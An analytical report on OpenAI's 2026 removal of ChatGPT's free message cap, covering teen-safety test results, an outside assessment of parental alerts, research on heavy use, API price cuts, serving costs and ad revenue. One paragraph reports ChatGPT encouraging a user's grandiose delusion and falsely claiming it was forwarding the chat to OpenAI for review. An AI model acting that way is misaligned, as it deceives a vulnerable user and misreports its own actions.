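| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

Luna's failure rate on eating disorders fell from 36.5% to 19.0%, and its rate on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities fell from 27.5% to 14.3%. Both rates are still high for a test of how a model treats children, even one made up of hard cases. Emotional reliance was the only category in which both models scored lower than before.

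OpenAI writes of "gains" in these results on age-restricted goods and sexual content, then says it observed no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 models. The two statements are difficult to reconcile. It also doesn't mention eating disorders as a gain, although that gain was the largest.

A rise from 63.5% to 81.0% would normally count as significant if each model had answered more than about 50 independent questions. Either OpenAI used very few questions or a stricter statistical test, or its sentence about significance doesn't apply to every row. The improvement is probably real, but its exact size isn't reliable.

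OpenAI says it gave the models extra training for teenage users, so that they avoid romantic roleplay and age-restricted challenges and don't present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. When a teenager seems to need support, the model should encourage them to talk to someone they trust, such as a parent or teacher.

### What teenagers and their parents got

Twelve days after the August announcement, OpenAI combined its protections for teenagers into a single package, ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the package limits sensitive content, suggests breaks and identifies ChatGPT as AI. Users get it automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18.

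ChatGPT already had break reminders. In July, OpenAI had announced in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT would see them more often.

Parents who link their account to their child's can set Quiet Hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and turn off voice or image generation. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that parents can't read their child's chats. OpenAI instead alerts them in some high-risk situations, such as signs of possible self-harm, and said in August that it was adding alerts about eating disorders.

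Quiet Hours are the closest replacement for the old message cap. They are more useful for families because a parent can block the hours when a child should be asleep, whereas the cap applied at any time of day.

### An outside test of the teen protections

The most detailed outside test since August was much less favorable than OpenAI's. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts for the test, about half before the teen version launched and half after.

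Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay, and it generally didn't provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. Clinicians who reviewed the answers judged much of the crisis advice sound. In one series about eating disorders, ChatGPT recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly told the user to involve her mother and a pediatrician. This fits the higher eating-disorder scores in OpenAI's own tests.

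ChatGPT was less reliable at directing teenagers to help. Psychiatrists had identified 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. The table shows how often ChatGPT's answers to those prompts included each kind of support.

| Included in the answer | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
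| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

On prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of ChatGPT's answers that included a hotline fell from 88% before the launch to 77% afterwards. The share of its answers to the 201 prompts that ended with a question, often one that checked whether the user was safe, fell from 28% to 2%.

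The assessment can't show that the teen version caused these changes. The first round ran from 13 July to 17 August on Plus accounts, where Sol replaced GPT-5.5 Instant on 6 August. The second round used paid and free accounts. The institute warns that it can't separate a change of model from a change of settings.

The length of the answers suggests that the model was part of the cause. Answers in the second round were about half as long, and OpenAI had just retuned Sol to be briefer. A model that learns to leave out unnecessary detail may also leave out a phone number or a question about safety. OpenAI could test this possible explanation by running the same prompts on both models with identical settings.

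### The dispute over parental alerts

The institute also tested whether parents would find out about a crisis. Its testers set up more than a dozen new free accounts, linked each one to a parent's account, and openly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. The institute's longer tests produced only four alerts across both rounds, all on accounts that testers had used for weeks.

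An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that the testers hadn't waited long enough, because linked accounts take several hours to activate. The institute replied that several of its accounts had passed the activation period and still produced no alerts.

OpenAI's objection weakens the test result but doesn't fully explain it. The institute doesn't say how many accounts had passed the three-hour waiting period, so the missing alerts may come from fewer accounts than the headline result implies. But OpenAI added the waiting period to its help page only after reviewing the assessment. Until then, a parent who linked accounts during an emergency would have had no reason to expect a delay.

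The institute takes money from charities and industry, including makers of products it evaluates, and says it keeps full editorial control. OpenAI also has an interest in the results of its own teen safety tests, and it describes its procedure in much less detail than the institute does.

Teenagers can also miss the protections entirely. Over seven days, testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts that suggested a much younger user. In some, they said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never moved the accounts to the teen version.

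### Did the old cap protect anyone?

A message cap might protect heavy users by interrupting them. Someone still arguing with ChatGPT about a conspiracy theory at two in the morning could run out of messages and go to bed.

The old cap was a poor tool for this because users who reached it could continue with the mini model. It also applied equally to 20 questions about algebra and 20 messages about suicide. It could have switched a person in crisis to a weaker model partway through the conversation.

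Removing the cap may therefore have changed which model answers heavy users more than whether they can keep chatting. OpenAI's August tests don't include GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, the old fallback, so it isn't clear whether Luna handles these conversations better or worse. But some people probably stopped when they saw the limit notice or found the mini model less engaging, and those reasons to stop are gone.

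Free users still have a limit on the length of a single chat, which may prevent some very long conversations but could also weaken the break reminders. The institute saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. It saw none in three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. If the reminders depend on the length of one chat, as the institute suspects, a teenager who opens a new chat whenever the old one fills up could chat all evening without seeing one.

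### What research says about heavy use

The clearest research on heavy use predates the August change. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) summarises two studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in March 2025. In one, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it.

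This doesn't establish that heavy use caused the loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants largely chose how long to chat, so lonely people may have chatted more. The other study found that emotional use of ChatGPT was rare overall and concentrated in a small group.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and that about 0.15% showed signs of emotional dependence, though the two groups may overlap. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put each group at about 1.2 million people a week. At the 1 billion users OpenAI now reports, the same shares would be about 1.5 million people each.

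There is firmer evidence that long conversations are harder to keep safe. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. A model might point someone to a hotline at first and then give a harmful answer many messages later. The August self-harm results fit that description.

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of chats between ChatGPT and one user, Allan Brooks. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks tried to report this, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was sending the conversation to OpenAI for review. Adler later ran the chats through OpenAI's own safety tools, which repeatedly flagged the messages.

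A million words in a month is about 33,000 a day. If a question and its answer average 400 words together, that is more than 80 exchanges a day. The limits listed in March would have given a free user about 50 a day on the main model. A cap might have interrupted Brooks, though a mini model could have continued the same story. The case also involved an older model, so it is weak evidence of how Luna would behave.

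NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes another case. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts and hid them from her therapist and family before her death. The story was published in August 2026, but the events began in 2024, so unlimited chats can't have caused them. The case does show that a model's response in a crisis can matter whatever the message limit is.

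### Would OpenAI notice an increase in harm?

OpenAI's published tests wouldn't show the main effect of removing the cap, because they measure failures per message. Suppose a person in distress used to send 30 messages a day and now sends 60. If the failure rate stays at 1%, the person sees twice as many harmful answers.

To find out whether unlimited chatting adds risk, OpenAI would need to compare the number of failures per person on free accounts before and after the week of 10 August. It could also check whether more people now chat late at night or for several hours without a break. OpenAI already has the data, and publishing the results would be far more informative than another benchmark.

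More messages also mean more for people to review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny team reviewing disturbing chats couldn't keep up. If unlimited chats increase the volume, OpenAI will have to rely more on automated detection unless it hires more reviewers.

### OpenAI's case for wider access

OpenAI argues that limiting access also has downsides. In its August announcement, it said unlimited chats would let more people keep asking questions, develop an idea and get help when they need it. It makes a similar argument about teenagers, comparing keeping them away until adulthood with keeping an earlier generation off the internet. OpenAI says nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week.

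The argument is strongest for ordinary use. A student without a tutor gains a lot from asking a tenth question about the same equation, and very few such conversations become dangerous. The argument is weaker for someone who uses ChatGPT instead of talking to other people, because more chatting may be the problem. When a tester told ChatGPT that friends thought the tester talked to it too much, it accepted the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

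Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who wasn't involved in the institute's assessment, told NPR that "AI is not ready for children yet." He objects to chatbots that imitate human conversation, which they do with or without a message cap.

Removing the cap is easier to defend if more targeted protections replace it, such as break reminders and alerts to parents. The outside test found that these often failed to appear, so for now OpenAI's case for unlimited access is stronger for adults with everyday questions than for teenagers in distress.

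Newer models may reduce the risk, but subscribers got the latest improvement first. Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes OpenAI's notes, reports that GPT-6.2 made large gains in the company's teen tests on emotional reliance and disordered eating. In difficult conversations, 91–94% of GPT-6.2's answers met OpenAI's safety policies, compared with 77–80% for GPT-6.

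## How can OpenAI afford unlimited free chats, and what does it gain?

Text chats on GPT-5.6 Luna cost very little to run, and OpenAI now earns money from free users by showing them ads. At the price OpenAI charges developers, a thousand typical messages to Luna cost about 78 cents. By November, ads in ChatGPT were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $2 billion, which would pay for more than 2 trillion such messages.

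OpenAI still loses billions of dollars a quarter, so its investors help pay for what it gives away. But free text chats probably account for only a small share of those losses. Unlimited chats give OpenAI more conversations in which to show ads and give people less reason to try a rival. It isn't clear whether the change has increased or reduced the number of paying subscribers.

### Luna's 80% price cut

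On 30 July, a week before the August announcement, OpenAI cut Luna's API price by 80%. Developers had paid $1 per million input tokens (the text they send to the model) and $6 per million output tokens (the text it writes). They now pay $0.20 and $1.20, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). OpenAI cut Terra's price by 20% and left Sol's unchanged.

The cut lowered Luna's price from a fifth of Sol's to a twenty-fifth. It also made Luna cheaper than small models from OpenAI's rivals, such as Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at $1.50 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, at $5 (Willison, 2026). Willison, a software developer whose blog post came out the same day, moved a demonstration site from Gemini to Luna.

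OpenAI's post quotes the president of Replit, a company that makes coding tools, who called Luna "the closest we've come to intelligence too cheap to meter," and within about two weeks OpenAI had made text chats unlimited for free users.

### How OpenAI made its models cheaper to run

OpenAI says it could lower the price because its models had become more efficient. It explained the engineering a day earlier in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026).

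Some of the savings came from rewriting kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models). A GPU can calculate quickly and still waste time waiting for data from memory. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the kernels to reduce this waiting, for instance by doing some calculations in advance and others at the same time. This and other kernel work lowered the cost of serving the model by 20%.

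OpenAI also improved its use of speculative decoding, a method in which a small model drafts text and the main model checks it. The main model then doesn't have to run once for every token. The process has three steps:

1. The small draft model quickly proposes the next few tokens, say four.
2. The main model checks all four in a single run.
3. The system keeps the proposals up to the first one the main model rejects, replaces that one with the main model's own choice, and starts again from there.

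If the main model accepts three tokens and corrects the fourth, it has produced four tokens in one run rather than four runs. The method works well because much of any text is easy to predict. For example, even a very small model will propose "America" after "the United States of". In the standard version of the method, the draft model affects the speed of the answer but not its quality, because the main model checks every token and corrects those it rejects.

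Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its own draft model, and the improved version made token generation over 15% more efficient. That gain comes only from improving the draft model, so speculative decoding as a whole probably saves much more.

Better routing helped too. OpenAI assigns each request to a group of chips according to location, free capacity, the length of the conversation and other factors. If one group has a queue while another is idle, OpenAI is paying for chips it isn't using. OpenAI says balancing the load better "dramatically reduced" its costs, but it doesn't give a number.

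### Do these savings explain the price cut?

The two published figures account for well under half of the 80% reduction. Suppose a batch of answers used to cost $1.00 to produce. The new kernels bring that down to 80 cents. If the same hardware then produces 15% more tokens, the cost falls to 80 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 70 cents. Routing and all other improvements would have to cut the remaining cost by 71% to reach 20 cents.

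Even this calculation favors OpenAI's explanation, because it assumes that Luna gained as much as Sol. OpenAI reports the draft-model gain only for Sol. A small model may gain less from speculative decoding, because a draft model has to be much smaller than the main model to save time.

The other prices also suggest that efficiency wasn't the only reason. If OpenAI had simply passed on savings shared by the whole family, the three models' prices should have fallen by similar percentages. A saving of about 30% would be much closer to Terra's 20% cut than to Luna's 80%.

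Luna's price is also not a reliable measure of what it costs OpenAI to run. OpenAI may have been making a large profit on Luna at the July price and decided to accept a smaller one. In July, Terra was priced at half of Sol's price and Luna at a fifth. Because these proportions are so round, OpenAI may have based the prices more on each model's place in the range than on its running cost. It could even be selling Luna at a loss to attract developers.

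eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* (2026) presents the cut partly as competition with Google and Chinese startups for developers who need a cheap model. This is the writer's interpretation, but it would explain why OpenAI cut Luna's price so much more than Terra's.

OpenAI doesn't publish what Luna costs to run. The list price is the best available guide, though the cost is probably somewhat lower, since companies don't usually sell below cost.

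### What a free message costs

Output tokens cost six times as much as input tokens, largely because a model can read all its input in one run.

Suppose a free user asks a question partway through a short chat. The input is 1,500 tokens, including the earlier messages and OpenAI's instructions to the model, and the answer is 400 tokens, or about 300 words.

- Input: 1,500 × $0.20 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00030
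- Output: 400 × $1.20 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00048

The total is $0.00078, or 78 cents per thousand messages. Shorter answers also save money. Luna wrote 18% less than GPT-5.5 Instant in OpenAI's main health test, and the same reduction here would lower the cost of the message by about 11%.

If 900 million of ChatGPT's 1 billion weekly users are on Free or Go, and each sends an average of three messages a day, they send 2.7 billion messages a day in total. At list price, those messages would cost $2.1 million a day. The 900 million and the three messages are both guesses, because OpenAI's August announcements don't give either number.

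The table shows the yearly bill by message type and model. The Think rows assume 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and the long-chat row assumes 20,000 tokens of input.

| If free users sent 2.7 billion messages a day | Average cost per message | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answers from Luna | 0.08 cents | $0.8 billion |
| 7% of messages use Think | 0.10 cents | $1.0 billion |
| Every message uses Think | 0.44 cents | $4.3 billion |
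| Every message comes late in a long chat | 0.45 cents | $4.4 billion |
| Quick answers at Luna's old price | 0.39 cents | $3.8 billion |
| Quick answers at Sol's price | 1.95 cents | $19.2 billion |

A message costs OpenAI more than five times as much with Think, but if 7% of messages use it, the total cost rises by only about a third. The 7% is Altman's figure for free users' use of reasoning models under the old router. OpenAI can therefore leave Think uncapped as long as most people don't use it for everything.

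Long chats are expensive because the model has to take the earlier conversation into account for each reply. OpenAI can reduce this cost by caching, or saving the model's work on earlier text and reusing it. The maximum chat length also limits the cost of any one message.

At list price, the same quick answers would cost 25 times as much on Sol as on Luna (last row of the table), which is why OpenAI is much more likely to offer unlimited chats on Luna.

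### What did removing the cap add?

OpenAI was already answering free users' messages before August, so most of the $0.8 billion is an existing expense. The new expense comes from the extra messages people send without a cap.

If 5% of those 900 million users each sent 30 more messages a day, the extra 1.35 billion daily messages would cost about $380 million a year. The increase in cost would be smaller if some of them replaced messages that users had previously sent to the mini model, which also cost money to run.

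OpenAI can afford a very active person. Someone who sends 200 messages a day would cost about $4.70 a month at list price. But a script that sends 20,000 a day would cost about $470 a month, which explains why OpenAI attached abuse guardrails to an offer it calls unlimited.

These estimates leave out web searches, safety filters, staff, model training and legal costs. The Next Web notes that OpenAI faces lawsuits alleging that excessive chatbot use harmed vulnerable users, including minors, and argues that removing the limits increases this legal risk. A few large settlements could cost OpenAI more than providing text chats to many users.

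### Where ChatGPT shows ads

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. Ads may appear on the Free and Go plans, but not on Plus, Pro or the business plans. OpenAI said in June that it doesn't show ads to accounts it has identified as belonging to people under 18.

The ad business expanded quickly around the time of the August change. As of 6 August, OpenAI listed seven countries where companies could buy ads, according to Notebookcheck: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By the end of the month, OpenAI said there were more than 40. The two counts may cover different ways of buying, because the larger one includes sales through OpenAI's own team and its partners. *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (Rijo, 2026) put the number at 63 on 24 September, and The Information's *OpenAI Expands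 ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put it at 83 by October.

Advertisers can buy ads in these countries, but users there may not all see them. In December, OpenAI told free users only that ads may appear "in certain countries".

OpenAI chooses ads based on the conversation. Someone planning a new kitchen might see an ad for a flooring company. Depending on the country and the user's settings, OpenAI may also use the person's other ChatGPT activity. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system in which a language model uses several messages to work out what the user wants, and advertisers then compete in an auction for the space.

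This gives OpenAI a reason to want longer conversations. A single question about floors could come from a student, a tenant or a builder. After five more messages about budgets and room sizes, it's much clearer that the person plans to buy something.

OpenAI says it labels ads clearly, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and doesn't let them influence what ChatGPT writes. It also says advertisers can't see people's private conversations.

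### Do the ads pay for the chats?

On the assumptions above, ad revenue probably covers the estimated text bill of $2.1 million a day. OpenAI reports ad revenue as an annualized run rate, which projects revenue from a recent period over a full year. The table converts each figure to a daily amount for comparison with the text bill.

| Time in 2026 | Annualized ad revenue | Amount per day |
|---|---|---|
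| Late March | $100 million | $0.3 million |
| End of August | $1 billion | $2.7 million |
| Before the holiday shopping season | $2 billion | $5.5 million |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | $8.2 million |

The March figure comes from Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026) and the August figure from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave the other two at an industry event in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Companies spend heavily on advertising around Cyber Monday, so the $3 billion pace may not last, and the $2 billion figure is a better guide to an ordinary week.

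At $2 billion a year, ads would bring in about $2 for every thousand free messages, which cost 78 cents at list price. The free plan as a whole may still not make a profit, because ads also have to help pay for image creation, file analysis and voice, and OpenAI spends money selling the ads and building the system that shows them.

OpenAI will probably miss its original goal for ads by a wide margin. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone* reports that the company said in April it expected to make $2.5 billion from them in 2026. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* described that target as closer after the August milestone. But even if ads had earned money at a rate of $1 billion a year from their first day in February until the end of August, $2 billion a year from then until Cyber Monday, and $3 billion a year through December, they would bring in only about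 $1.3 billion in 2026. The true figure is probably lower, because ads reached the $1 billion and $2 billion rates later than this assumes.

It is also unclear how well the ads work for advertisers. OpenAI's August post mentions an online shop that earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days. A few days earlier, advertising agencies had complained on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Both accounts are anecdotal, and OpenAI chose its example to attract advertisers.

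The number of advertisers is more informative. The Information reports that it rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. OpenAI had opened a self-service system for buying ads in May. Axios (2026) describes such systems as a way for technology companies to reach a much broader range of advertisers. Many of the new advertisers may be small businesses testing ChatGPT ads with small budgets, and some will stop if the ads don't bring in sales.

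### OpenAI's losses are much larger than the text bill

OpenAI has no overall profit to pay for free chats with. In 2025 it reportedly took in $13.07 billion in revenue (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026) and spent $34 billion (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026, citing the *Financial Times*).

OpenAI is still losing money. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the latest quarter, or nearly $150 million a day. A year of quick text answers would cost an estimated $0.8 billion, about five days of those losses. Ending free text chats would therefore do very little to make OpenAI profitable, even if the true cost is several times higher.

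OpenAI has the money to continue for now. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a forecast that the company will use up $45 billion in cash this year. A source familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that rate, the money would last almost three years if all of it is available to spend.

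Investors may become less patient. OpenAI is reportedly struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, although it has already lowered both the amount and its target valuation. If it needs to reduce costs, it is more likely to cut back the free plan's more expensive features, such as images and voice, than ordinary text.

### What has happened to users and subscriptions since August?

The available figures don't show whether unlimited chats changed how many people use ChatGPT or pay for it. The Next Web reported that ChatGPT passed 1 billion monthly users in May. OpenAI was reporting 1 billion weekly users by 6 August and "more than 1 billion weekly active users" on 31 August. A weekly count leaves out people who use ChatGPT only once or twice a month, so usage was clearly growing before OpenAI removed the cap. The two August figures are too vague to show whether the change had any effect.

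The number of users is also a poor measure of how much they chat. Removing a message cap should mainly affect people who already use ChatGPT a lot, and each of them counts as one user whether they send five messages or 500.

Sacra, a research firm that studies private companies, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $40 billion in July. By the end of November it was about $50 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini and Landymore both cite, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below OpenAI's internal target. 东方财富网's *营收增长失速！OpenAI 11月年化收入500亿美元 比预期少20%* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that consumer and business spending had both grown less than OpenAI expected since the end of September.

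This rules out a large surge in upgrades during the autumn, but it doesn't show that unlimited free chats caused people to cancel. The *Journal* mainly blames the disappointing reception of GPT-6.2, and OpenAI's competitors also released new models.

Consumer revenue may already have been growing slowly in the third quarter, when OpenAI removed the cap. OpenAI told Forlini that its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in that quarter, while Landymore reports 50% growth for the whole company. If businesses accounted for $45 of every $100 in revenue at the start, business revenue would have grown to $90 and the total to $150. All other revenue, including personal subscriptions and ads, would have risen only from $55 to $60.

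The calculation is only weak evidence that subscriptions didn't grow much. Its starting share of 45% is a guess based on Sacra's estimate that businesses now provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, and the growth figures may not measure exactly the same thing. Figures for new subscriptions and cancellations on each plan would show how much subscriptions grew.

### Why did OpenAI remove the cap?

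OpenAI explains the change through its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and called the August update "a concrete step toward more abundant intelligence." OpenAI may well be sincere, and free users did benefit. But it had the same mission when it capped free messages, so the mission doesn't explain why it removed the cap in August. Luna's price fell a week earlier, which explains the timing much better.

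Competition is another likely reason. The Next Web called the change "a clear play" to keep ChatGPT's user base growing and avoid losing people to Claude, Gemini and other free chatbots. The article cites no figures on people leaving, and ChatGPT's audience had been growing. Still, a person who hits a message cap halfway through a task can open a rival's app in seconds and might keep using it.

Forlini reports that Google's newest model is taking market share, according to data from OpenRouter. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to models from many companies, so its data doesn't show where free users chat. OpenAI's price cut for developers is better evidence that it is competing hard on cheap models.

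OpenAI also wants free users to upgrade, and it offers them Plus beside the Think button. But removing the cap took away one of the most common reasons to pay. People may still subscribe to get past the remaining limits on files and images, but someone who only types will now run into limits less often.

OpenAI loses revenue when a subscriber moves to the free plan, because a subscriber brings in far more than a typical free user. If ads earn $2 billion a year from 900 million people, each person brings in about $2.20. A Plus subscription brings in $240 a year, as much as the ads shown to about 108 people. A Go subscription brings in $96, so if a Go subscriber switches because text is now unlimited on both plans, OpenAI needs the ad revenue from about 43 people to replace that subscription. Advertisers probably pay much more than average to reach people in rich countries, so the difference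 is smaller there.

OpenAI may have decided that few people who wanted only more text messages would have paid for them. If so, it earns more by showing them ads than by turning them away. This is a guess, as OpenAI hasn't explained how it weighed subscriptions against ads.

Advertising is the commercial motive with the most direct evidence, although the 6 August announcement doesn't mention it. At the end of August, OpenAI described an "advertising-supported free tier" that helps keep ChatGPT available. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) reports that OpenAI was under pressure to justify its $852 billion valuation before selling shares to the public. A fast-growing ad business would help with that, but ads made up only 2.5% of annualized revenue in August, according to 정 (2026), *챗GPT, 200일 만에 연간 환산 광고매출 10억달러 돌파*, a Korean news report.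 At the $2 billion pace, they would be about 4% of the November total.

The clearest link between ads and message limits dates from February, when OpenAI began testing ads and let free users turn them off "in exchange for fewer daily free messages."

It is unclear whether turning off ads still limits free users' messages after the August change. Notebookcheck still described that limit in its article on the ad business half a year after the launch, but in its December FAQ, OpenAI promises unlimited everyday text on the free plan and mentions no exception for people who turn off ads. Free users can check the ad settings for a message limit before turning ads off.
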